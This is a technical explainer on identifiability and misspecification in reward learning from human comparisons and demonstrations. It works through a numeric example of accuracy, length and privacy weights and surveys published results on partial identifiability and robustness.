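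For pairs that differ only in accuracy, with a weight of 1, the information p(1 − p)Δ² is greatest when the difference is about 2.4 units. Raters then choose the more accurate answer 92% of the time, so the most informative of these pairs do not split the raters evenly. One such comparison gives as much information as 2.2 comparisons with a one-unit difference. Two identical answers do split the raters evenly, but comparing them gives no information because Δ is zero.

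Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing pairs, on two datasets and with three language models. One rule picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even, and another picks those with the largest predicted gap in reward. Two rules from classical experimental design did best, and their results were stable across datasets and models. Shen and colleagues recommend the rule that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. This rule therefore favours pairs with varied features and uncertain outcomes. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also treats the choice of pairs as a problem of experimental design, because generating extra answers is cheap while human labels are expensive.

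In the running example, the determinant is 39.3 × 42.8 × 0, or zero, which shows the analyst that some information is missing. In the Bayesian version of the rule, however, the analyst adds the prior's information to the matrix to avoid a zero determinant. With prior standard deviations of 1, the determinant becomes 40.3 × 43.8 × 1, or about 1,765, which no longer shows that the choices left information missing. An analyst using the Bayesian version should therefore check the eigenvalues before adding the prior.

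Small datasets have a related problem, which statisticians call separation. With only ten accuracy comparisons, there is a 4% chance that all ten raters pick the more accurate answer. If they do, every increase in the accuracy weight makes the data more probable, so no finite weight fits best. Most software still returns a finite weight because it penalises large ones. As Li and Xu point out, the size of that weight depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, so a finite estimate is not evidence that the data were informative.

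### Why screening one weight at a time is not enough

Wu and colleagues chose which reactor parameters to calibrate by their Sobol indices. Applied to reward weights, this method shows that the choices can't reveal the privacy weight, because its index is zero for every pair. It doesn't detect that the choices can't separate the weights of features that always differ together.

Longer answers often contain more correct facts. Suppose that in all 400 pairs, one answer is both one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the other. The log-odds of choosing that answer are then w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on accuracy and w₂ is the weight on length. If the two weights have independent priors with equal variances, each accounts for half the variance of the log-odds, so each has a Sobol index of 0.5. Both weights would pass any reasonable screening, but the data determine only their sum.

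The Fisher information matrix shows the problem. With log-odds of 1.8, p(1 − p) is 0.122, and the matrix for the two weights is:

48.7 × [1 1; 1 1]

Its eigenvalues are 97.4, for raising both weights together, and 0, for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. The analyst can estimate the sum of the weights as 1.8, with a standard error of 0.14, but can't estimate each weight separately. Weights of 1 and 0.8 fit exactly as well as weights of 1.8 and 0, or of −5 and 6.8. The drag-and-mass example had the same problem, but here the analyst can solve it by choosing different pairs, without a new instrument.

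A few exceptions to the pattern help, but less than one would expect from the total number of comparisons. Suppose that in 20 of the 400 pairs only accuracy differs. The zero eigenvalue disappears, so the weights are now identifiable in principle, but the standard errors are 0.50 for accuracy and 0.53 for length, more than three times as large as in the original design. The other 380 pairs add information only about the sum of the two weights, so the estimate of the accuracy weight in effect comes from the 20 pairs alone. Reporting "400 comparisons" as its basis would overstate the relevant data by a factor of 20.

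In a large reward model, a zero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix corresponds to a combination of the network's features, with no label such as "privacy" or "length as opposed to accuracy". To find out what the combination means, somebody has to look at answers that differ along it. People may also hold values that none of the features represent, and the Fisher matrix can't be used to detect those because it covers only the weights in the model.

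### An error bound that ignores the missing directions

A theorem stating that the estimates converge to the truth can seem to settle the matter. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove such a theorem for linear rewards, and it is worth reading closely because of the way it measures error. Let e be the list of differences between the estimated and the true weights, and let Σ be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

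√(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of weights, and C is a constant. B is the analyst's assumed upper limit on the overall size of the weights, and λ is a small positive number the analyst chooses. The number γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward the assumptions allow. It shrinks exponentially as rewards grow, because choices become nearly certain.

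The left side weights the error in each direction by how much the compared answers differed in that direction. In the running example, the diagonal entries of Σ are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for length and 0 for privacy. Suppose the estimates are off by 0.1 for accuracy, 0.1 for length and 2 for privacy. Leaving aside λ, the measured error is √(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0 × 4), or 0.1. It would be the same for any error in the privacy estimate, including none.

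The λ term gives the privacy error a little weight, but it also adds λB² to the right side. Solving for the privacy error gives an upper limit that never falls below C × B, however many comparisons there are. So the theorem guarantees roughly no more about privacy than the analyst assumed at the start. The bound is correct and its rate is close to the best possible, but it guarantees good predictions only for comparisons like those in the dataset.

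### Constants and scale

Even if the pairs cover every feature, the choices don't reveal the overall scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. The usual convention, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), is to set the constant so that the scores add up to zero. A score of 3 therefore means only that an answer beats one with a score of 2, not that it is good. This is enough to pick the best of several answers, but not to decide whether to answer at all, unless raters also compared answers with giving no answer.

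The scale of the weights can't be separated from the rater's consistency, so an accuracy weight of 1 means only that one unit of accuracy is worth as much as one unit of the rater's noise. If the developer hired raters with the same values who were half as consistent, the fitted weights for accuracy and length would drop from 1 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.4, but their ratio would still be 1.25.

For many purposes, only the ratio matters. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if people are Boltzmann-rational, an analyst who assumes the wrong value of β still infers a reward that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. Scale matters when the reward is compared with something outside it, such as money, or with the reward of another person who answers with a different degree of consistency.

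Noise in the raters' choices also helps the analyst estimate the weights. If raters always chose the more accurate answer, any positive accuracy weight would fit, and comparisons of accuracy against length would show only which weight was larger. The analyst can tell that accuracy is worth 1.25 times as much as length only because raters sometimes choose the less accurate or the shorter answer, and do so at different rates. This inference depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

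### Rewards that accumulate over many steps

The running example has one answer per question. When a person drives across a city, or a rater compares two clips of a robot, the reward accumulates over a sequence of steps, called a trajectory, and there is more room for ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much ambiguity would remain with unlimited data and a correct choice model. They group all possible reward functions so that two are in the same group exactly when they would produce the same data, and they call this grouping the invariance partition of the data source. Data can reveal which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is. In the running example, each group contains all the rewards with the same accuracy and length weights, regardless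 of privacy weight.

Two changes to a reward function keep it in the same group for many kinds of data. One is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ is the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a bridge has a potential of 10, while every other place has 0. Driving onto the bridge then adds 9 to the reward. Driving off it one step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the earlier step. These cancel, so the driver has no reason to change route, and an observer can't tell whether the bonus and the penalty are there.

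The other change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a road is clear half the time and jammed the other half. A driver who gets 4 from a clear road and −2 from a jammed one will use it exactly as often as a driver who gets 1 in either case.

Skalse and colleagues prove, for each data source, which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same. None of these sources reveals the reward for steps that can't happen.

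| Data source | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting points |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
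| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of any length | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards |

Noisy comparisons of fragments are the most informative data in the table. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on comparing every pair of fragments many times, and on Boltzmann noise, which reveals the size of a reward difference as well as its sign.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) reach less favourable conclusions about fragments in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Researchers usually assume that raters compare two fragments by the sum of the rewards within each. Under this assumption, the paper finds three situations in which even unlimited data would not determine the best behaviour.

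In the simplest case, the rater chooses without noise. Suppose a safe action always gives 0, while a risky one is equally likely to give a loss of 10 or a win of unknown value. A perfectly consistent rater who sees the outcomes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. These preferences are the same whether the win is worth 9, so that the safe action is better on average, or 11, so that the risky one is. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two values.

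Even noisy choices between equally long fragments can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step, because it changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. But when a task can end at different times, that constant can reverse which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead of −1, the best behaviour is to avoid the goal forever.

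The discount factor is also impossible to learn if each fragment is a single step, because the comparison then involves no delay. Knox and colleagues note that developers fine-tune language models in this setting. Neither the discount factor nor the constant matters for a model that gives one answer and stops, but both would matter if the developer reused the reward for a system that takes many steps and controls when it stops.

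Noisy comparisons of fragments leave nothing undetermined in the table but leave the constant undetermined here, because the two papers allow different comparisons. Skalse and colleagues include fragments of unequal length, even a single step against no step. Comparing those two shows whether a step is worth +1 or −1. They also treat the discount factor as known. Knox and colleagues assume that both fragments have the same length, which is how researchers usually collect such data. The constant is therefore undetermined partly because of which comparisons people are asked to make.

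Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge fragments by regret, meaning how far each fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons lead to a reward with the right optimal behaviour, even without noise. They also found that regret predicted people's choices better in a simulated delivery task. The proof assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is plausible for deliveries on a small grid but less so for tasks that a rater couldn't do.

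### When ignorance changes the decision

An unidentified direction is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. To test this, Skalse and colleagues group rewards by the data they would produce and again by the decision they would lead to, then check whether rewards in the same data group always fall in the same decision group.

With a linear reward, the test is easy to apply. Suppose a developer uses the fitted weights to choose between two new answers. If both protect privacy equally well, the privacy weight doesn't affect the choice, so the developer doesn't need to know it. More generally, unknown weights don't matter if the difference between the new answers is a linear combination of differences already in the dataset. If accuracy and length always differed equally in the data, the developer can still rank new answers that differ equally in both, but can't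 tell whether padding an answer without making it more accurate improves it. If the true weights were 1.8 for accuracy and 0 for length, a fit that split the sum evenly would add 0.9 to the reward for each unit of padding, even though padding is worth nothing.

Privacy is the harmful case in the running example. Analysts usually penalise large weights, or equivalently use a prior centred on zero. Since nothing in the data pulls the privacy weight away from zero, the fit returns exactly 0. Now consider a new answer that is half a unit more accurate than the current one, is equally long, and is one unit worse at protecting privacy:

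fitted score = 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0 = +0.5

true value = 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5

The fitted reward predicts that raters would prefer the new answer 62% of the time, but they would actually prefer it 18% of the time. No test on held-out comparisons from the same dataset could reveal this error, because those comparisons don't involve privacy either. Li and Xu prove more generally that setting every unidentified combination of weights to zero leaves the predicted choices for all the compared pairs unchanged.

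The full posterior shows uncertainty that the fitted score leaves out. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for the privacy weight, the new answer's score is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.0, so there is a 31% chance that it is negative. Even this estimate depends on the prior, which places the true weight of 2 at two standard deviations from the mean. A developer who trains a model to maximise the fitted score ignores this uncertainty. Training also makes the error worse than it is in a single comparison, because training searches for answers with high scores. When the score counts every gain in accuracy and no loss of privacy, the search will accept any loss of privacy in exchange for greater accuracy.

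For rewards that accumulate over many steps, Skalse and Abate find that demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person determine how the reward ranks the possible ways of behaving, as long as nothing changes between learning and use. Only potential shaping and S′-redistribution remain unknown, and neither affects that ranking. If the person instead always acts optimally, the data still determine the best behaviour, but in general not the ranking of the rest. That is a drawback if the machine can't find the best behaviour and has to settle for something worse.

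These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. A road that is clear 90% of the time would be worth 3.4 to one of the two drivers who use the half-jammed road equally often, and 1 to the other. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that for any change in the environment's dynamics, however small, some rewards that fit the original data perfectly are at distance 1 from each other.

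The same is true of the discount factor. The bonus and the penalty for the bridge cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.95 the bonus is still 9 while the penalty is worth 9.5, so crossing the bridge has a net effect of −0.5. With a potential of 1,000 instead of 10, the net effect would be −50. Since the data don't limit the potential, even a tiny change in the discount factor can have an arbitrarily large effect.

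These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and the result about changed dynamics holds only if the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. An analyst who assumes that drivers care only about time, tolls and scenery rules out most of the strange alternatives, because a weighted sum of those features can't reproduce an arbitrary bonus for entering a bridge and a penalty for leaving it. Since the data can't rule out those alternatives, the conclusions depend on having chosen the right features.

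Even if the environment stays the same, choices may not reveal the optimal policy if people discount the future hyperbolically, as much behavioural research suggests they do. A reward t steps away then counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k is a constant. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym, with k equal to 1. The reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit afterwards. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. They prove that when people discount in such ways, their observed behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the analyst models the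 discounting correctly.

### Deciding without the missing parameters

When a developer knows that a direction is unidentified, they can use a pessimistic rule proposed by Zhu and colleagues instead of setting its weight to zero. The rule takes all the weights that are compatible with the data and the assumed limits, finds each possible behaviour's lowest score under them, and picks the behaviour whose lowest score is highest. Since only differences in reward are identifiable, scores are measured relative to a reference, for which Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common features in the data. They construct a problem with four actions in which maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average however much data there is, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

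In the running example, suppose the developer uses the current answer as the reference, treats the accuracy weight as exactly 1, and assumes that the privacy weight is between 0 and 3. The new answer's score is then between −2.5 and +0.5, so the pessimistic rule keeps the current answer, which is correct. But the rule also rejects the opposite trade, an answer that is half a unit less accurate and one unit better at protecting privacy. That answer's score is between −0.5 and +2.5, and its true value is +1.5, but the rule rejects it because it might be slightly worse than the current answer. The rule guards against harm from the missing parameter but misses improvements that depend on it. Accordingly, the theorem guarantees good results only if the data cover the features of the best behaviour.

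Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest minimising the worst possible loss instead. They consider the test of Skalse and colleagues too coarse because it shows only whether the compatible rewards disagree, not how much loss the disagreement could cause. For each available decision, their method calculates the largest loss implied by any reward that fits the feedback, then chooses the decision for which this loss is smallest. They call the remaining loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that decision.

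The loss from choosing a behaviour is how much worse it is than the best one. In the privacy-improving example, accepting the new answer could lead to a loss of at most 0.5, while rejecting it could lead to a loss of 2.5. A developer who had to choose one of the two and wanted to keep the largest possible loss small would therefore accept the answer, although the pessimistic rule rejects it. For the original answer, which sacrifices privacy, the losses are reversed and both rules reject it.

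Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but the rewards compatible with six pieces of feedback give figures anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward, as most existing methods do, could give an error of up to 1.64.

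The estimate of 0.20 is fairly close to the truth, but the range is more informative. It includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't settle which way Alice would rather steer, and a developer who saw only the midpoint wouldn't know that. The range is finite only because Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. The range for the privacy weight also depends on assumed limits. If the developer allowed that weight to be anywhere from −3 to 3, accepting the answer that improves privacy could lead to a loss of 3.5 and rejecting it to a loss of 2.5, so the decision would flip.

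## Work out what a wrong model of the rater does

So far, the calculations have treated the raters' extra 0.8 for length as something they value. Here it is a bias again, so the true weight on length is 0. The analyst doesn't know this and fits the same Bradley-Terry model, with no bias term, to the same 400 comparisons.

### Where the estimates converge

The weights that make the recorded choices most probable also have the highest average log-probability per choice. As data accumulate, this average approaches its expected value under the process that really produces the choices. For one pair, let p be the real probability that a rater picks answer A, and q the probability that the model predicts. The expected log-probability is highest when q equals p. Otherwise it falls short of that maximum by

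p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The estimates converge to the weights that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real choices and the model, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Statisticians call these weights the pseudo-true value. This value equals the true weights if the model is correct and the data identify the weights. If the model is wrong, the estimates still converge, but generally to weights other than the true ones.

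Biased raters pick the longer answer 69% of the time. The true weight of 0 predicts 50%, a divergence of 0.074 per comparison. A weight of 0.8 predicts 69%, so its divergence is zero and 0.8 is the pseudo-true value. If 138 of 200 raters choose the longer answer, the estimate is log(138/62) = 0.80, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.10. These choices are about 2.7 million times as probable under a weight of 0.8 as under the true weight.

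Collecting ten times as many comparisons narrows the interval to between 0.71 and 0.89. The truth was five standard errors from the estimate and is now more than sixteen away. Wu and colleagues call this "fake identifiability". The error in the estimate also affects decisions. An answer that is one unit longer and half a unit less accurate gets a fitted score of +0.3 relative to the original, though its true value is −0.5.

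No test of fit on these data can detect the error. The fitted model correctly predicts that raters choose the more accurate answer 73% of the time and the longer one 69% of the time. It would also pass a test on held-out comparisons, because a true weight of 0 with a bias of 0.8 gives the same probabilities as a weight of 0.8 with no bias, or a weight of −1 with a bias of 1.8.

### A better width around the wrong centre

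Unlike the inverse of the Fisher information, the sandwich variance doesn't assume that the model is right:

variance of the estimates ≈ A⁻¹ B A⁻¹

A is the Fisher information under the model. B, which the analyst estimates from the data, is the actual variance of the log-likelihood's slope at the fitted weights. If the model is right, A equals B and the formula reduces to the usual A⁻¹.

The sandwich variance helps when choices scatter more than the model assumes. Suppose 20 raters each make ten of the length comparisons, and any two choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. B is then 1.9 times as large as A, the standard error rises from 0.15 to 0.21, and the interval widens to between 0.39 and 1.21, which still excludes the true value. The formula describes how estimates from repeated datasets would scatter around the pseudo-true value, so it doesn't measure how far that value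 is from the truth. If the choices are independent, the interval doesn't widen, because the model's probabilities are correct and A equals B.

Some biases do produce a detectable misfit between the model and the data. Suppose raters add 0.8 to the score of the longer answer, however much longer it is. If every pair differed by one unit of length, the pseudo-true weight on length would be 0.8 per unit. If every pair differed by two units, it would be 0.4, and with equal numbers of both it is about 0.49. In that mixed case, the fitted model predicts that raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time in one-unit pairs and 73% in two-unit pairs, but they actually choose it 69% of the time in both. With 100 pairs of each kind, a standard test of fit would detect this misfit only about 40% of the time, and the sandwich formula would widen the interval by about 2%.

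### When a small modelling error stays small

In the original example, the estimate is wrong by exactly the size of the bias. Researchers disagree about whether errors in the inferred reward usually match errors in the human model this closely. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study demonstrations, and measure the modelling error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions.

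Their first result is that if actions are continuous, then for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes but whose true reward parameters are far from the estimate. In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes whether they favour low or high numbers. The analyst sees a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the person's θ is actually near 0, and they behave almost exactly as the model predicts, except that they overvalue a tiny interval around 1 so much that any number inside it is a billion times as likely as the model predicts. Because the interval is so small, this barely affects the divergence from the model.

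Hong and colleagues don't consider this a realistic danger, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. The construction also needs a continuum of actions, so it doesn't apply to a choice between two answers.

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that when the reward parameters change in any direction, the log-probability of every action curves downwards at a rate of at least some positive constant c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

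(2/c) × divergence between the person and the model at the true parameters

The published proof mistakenly treats an average over choices made under the true reward as an average over choices made under the estimated one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The divergence between the real choices and the assumed model is lowest at the estimate and, by assumption, rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from it. Since the divergence is never negative, its value at the true parameters is at least c/2 times the squared error.

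The bound works well for the length weight alone. If the analyst knows that the weight is between 0 and 1, c is 0.197. With a divergence of 0.074, the estimate can be wrong by at most √(2 × 0.074/0.197) = 0.87, and it is wrong by 0.80. Because the bound is on the squared error, the divergence must fall a hundredfold to lower the bound on the error tenfold. Even a divergence of 0.001 allows an error of 0.1.

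Strong log-concavity can fail in simple problems. It implies that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter increases, it never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They then tested the relationship in simulations of three small grid worlds. A demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in an unintended direction. The demonstrator either underestimated this chance or discounted the future too steeply, while the analyst assumed neither bias. In both cases, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred value of the goal. These results are more reassuring than their theoretical limit for discounting errors, which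 is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a discount factor of 0.97 that the analyst takes to be 0.98, the limit guarantees only that the divergence is below 500.

The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and inferred the pad's position from the flight. Ten people played it, and many crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained one program to imitate all ten players and used it as the demonstrator. The analyst's model of the demonstrator mixed near-optimal play with this imitation. As the imitation's share grew, the inferred position became more accurate. Some improvement was inevitable because the last model in the series was identical to the demonstrator, but the error also shrank without sudden jumps along the way.

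### Directions that the bound does not protect

Each of these experiments infers a single number. With two or more reward weights, every Bradley-Terry comparison violates strong log-concavity. For a pair with feature differences Δ, the log-probability of either choice curves downwards by p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, which is also the pair's Fisher information. This curvature is zero in any direction perpendicular to Δ, and there is always at least one. If two answers differ only in length, for example, the accuracy weight is such a direction. The constant c is therefore zero, and the bound is infinite.

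The bound can be repaired, because the shorter argument needs downward curvature only on average over the dataset. The constant c then becomes the smallest eigenvalue of the average Fisher information, over the range of weights the analyst considers possible. In the running example, this eigenvalue is positive when the reward covers only accuracy and length, but zero once it includes privacy. Hong and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best, since they regard identifiability as a separate topic. But identifiability matters here, because a modelling error distorts the inferred weights most in the directions that the data constrain least.

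The earlier design in which accuracy and length nearly always differ together shows this. In 380 pairs one answer is both longer and more accurate, and in the other 20 only accuracy differs. Suppose that the 0.8 weight on length is a real preference rather than a bias, and that raters read the 20 unusual pairs a little carelessly, so that accuracy adds 0.8 to the log-odds there instead of 1. The divergence, averaged over all 400 pairs, is only 0.0002. But the fitted weights become 0.8 for accuracy and 1.0 for length instead of 1.0 and 0.8, an overall error of 0.28, and the analyst wrongly concludes that length matters more. In the original design, with 200 pairs for each feature, the same average divergence would cause an error of about 0.065.

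### Why small errors can still reverse the conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. If the reward depends only on accuracy, weights of 1 and 2 on accuracy are 1 apart but rank every pair of answers the same way, while weights of 0.1 and −0.1 are 0.2 apart but rank every pair in opposite ways.

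They use STARC distance, which first removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward, the parts that can't affect how the reward ranks behaviour. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and halves the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all behaviour identically, 1 if they rank it in opposite order, and about 0.71 if they are unrelated, like a reward for accuracy alone and a reward for length alone.

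Using this measure, Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model tolerates an error exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward would. The biased raters meet only part of this condition. They behave exactly like unbiased raters who value length at 0.8, but that reward isn't close to the true one. When the weights for accuracy and length are rescaled in the same way, the distance between the true reward, (1, 0), and the reward the raters seem to have, (1, 0.8), is 0.33.

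They then consider a person whose behaviour always stays within some small distance of the model's predictions. They prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the truth if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. Otherwise, two very different rewards can lead to almost the same behaviour. A person with the first reward who departs slightly from the model may then act exactly as the model predicts for someone with the second, so the analyst infers the second.

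No continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, meets this requirement. With an accuracy weight of 0.1, raters choose the more accurate answer 52.5% of the time, and with a weight of −0.1 they do so 47.5% of the time. As the weights shrink towards zero, both percentages approach 50%, but the two weights still rank the answers in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem with weak preferences persists even if all rewards have the same total size. A reward can get most of its size from parts that don't affect behaviour, such as a large bonus for driving onto a bridge and a matching penalty for leaving it. Adding either a faint liking for scenery or a faint dislike of it gives two rewards that are equally large and almost identical, number by number, but rank routes in opposite ways.

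Their results on wrong parameters are more negative. If the analyst assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the truth. Rewards that are equivalent at one discount factor can be almost opposite at another, as with the bridge bonus, so whichever one the analyst infers is far from at least one that might be true.

The same holds for a wrong belief about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which a person who steps right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight and 2 for moving diagonally, which also averages 1. Someone watching a person on this floor can't tell the two rewards apart, but on a dry floor, maximizing them means moving in opposite directions.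 A wrong value of β is still harmless, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

### How both results can be true

The two papers reach different conclusions about discounting because they allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues find that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate find that any error removes the guarantee. In Hong and colleagues' grid worlds, the only unknown is the value of the goal, so the analyst never considers a reward with a hidden bonus and a matching penalty. If such rewards are possible, the analyst can't use the data to rule them out, and Hong and colleagues' assumption of a unique best fit is false.

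They also give different kinds of guarantee. Skalse and Abate count a model as not robust if the analyst might confuse even one pair of rewards, however implausible the pair. Skalse and Abate note that one can instead consider only a set of rewards that probably contains the true one. If the model is robust on that set, the inferred reward is close to the true one with at least the probability that the set contains it. The guarantee then depends on the analyst's prior knowledge being right.

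Bounding the strength of preferences can also restore robustness to small changes in behaviour. Suppose the analyst knows that the accuracy weight has a magnitude between 0.5 and 3 but does not know its sign. Unbiased raters then choose the more accurate answer either at least 62% of the time or at most 38% of the time. The analyst infers the wrong sign only if a bias pushes the raters' choices past 50%, which takes a shift of at least 12 percentage points. The same reasoning extends to the multi-step Boltzmann model if the bounds apply to the reward after removing potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Rewards that differ by a given amount then always produce behaviour that differs by some minimum amount.

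The more optimistic paper applies better to single answers with a few known features. Potential shaping doesn't arise there, and in directions that the comparisons cover well, the error is roughly as large as the rater's bias, which isn't guaranteed to be small. The pessimistic results matter more when rewards accumulate over many steps, or when the reward model has so many features that some combinations hardly affect the data.

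### Options the person never considered

The analyst can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

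Suppose the cheap pack is better by 2 units, so that a shopper who sees both buys the expensive one only 12% of the time. If shoppers notice the cheap pack on one visit in five, they buy the expensive one 82% of the time overall. An analyst who assumes they always saw both concludes the expensive pack is better by 1.5 units. More data would make the analyst more confident in this wrong conclusion.

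Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among those available to them, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set was available. Regret is how much less true reward the robot then earned than it would have by assuming the correct set. The table shows the mean regret over 24 trials in each case.

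| Best path overall | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Too small | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | Too large | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Not available to the person | Too large | 0.23 |
| Not available to the person | Partly different | 2.06 |

When the best path was available, assuming too few alternatives tended to make the robot overconfident, and assuming too many made it underconfident. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same path from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the real one, the expected regret is zero.

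The last row is different because the person may have only bad paths to choose from. If the robot assumes that all the alternatives were better, it infers the opposite of the person's reward. In one trial, the person picked the less bad of two long paths through lava. Every other path in the robot's assumed set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long paths. The average regret of 2.06 depends heavily on a few such cases, the worst at 24.7. The median was zero in every row. The worst errors occur only when the robot's set lacks bad options that the person really had, so the researchers suggest assuming a large set.

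Comparison data avoid much of this problem because the analyst knows which two answers the rater saw, but the analyst still doesn't know which parts of them the rater read. A rater who overlooks a privacy leak in one answer is like the shopper who overlooks the cheaper pack.

### Assuming noise where there is bias

Inferring reward with a model that treats people's systematic biases as random noise can be worse than ignoring the data, though some analysts hope that enough noise will absorb the biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then inferred each person's reward while assuming Boltzmann rationality. They scored the result by the log loss, which is large when the posterior gives the true reward a low probability. In some cases the log loss was higher than that of the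 prior, which doesn't use the data.

The length bias also has this effect. With a standard normal prior, the 200 length comparisons reduce the probability density at the true weight by a factor of about 300,000.

In one of the paper's examples, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann model can't represent a limited horizon, so the analyst infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one.

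Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of the bias is often good enough. When the analyst assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, inference was often much better than when the analyst assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modelling short-sightedness as a steep discount rate helped even when the person had a fixed planning horizon. But in these simulations the analyst already knew roughly what the bias was, which an analyst can't learn from the choices in the running example.

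A correctly modelled bias can even make behaviour more informative. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward. Watching them reduced the log loss by only 0.004 from its starting value of 1.386. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and watching them reduced the log loss by 0.696. As with the reactor parameters, a reward parameter is easier to infer when changing it changes the observations more.

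### Misspecification in language models

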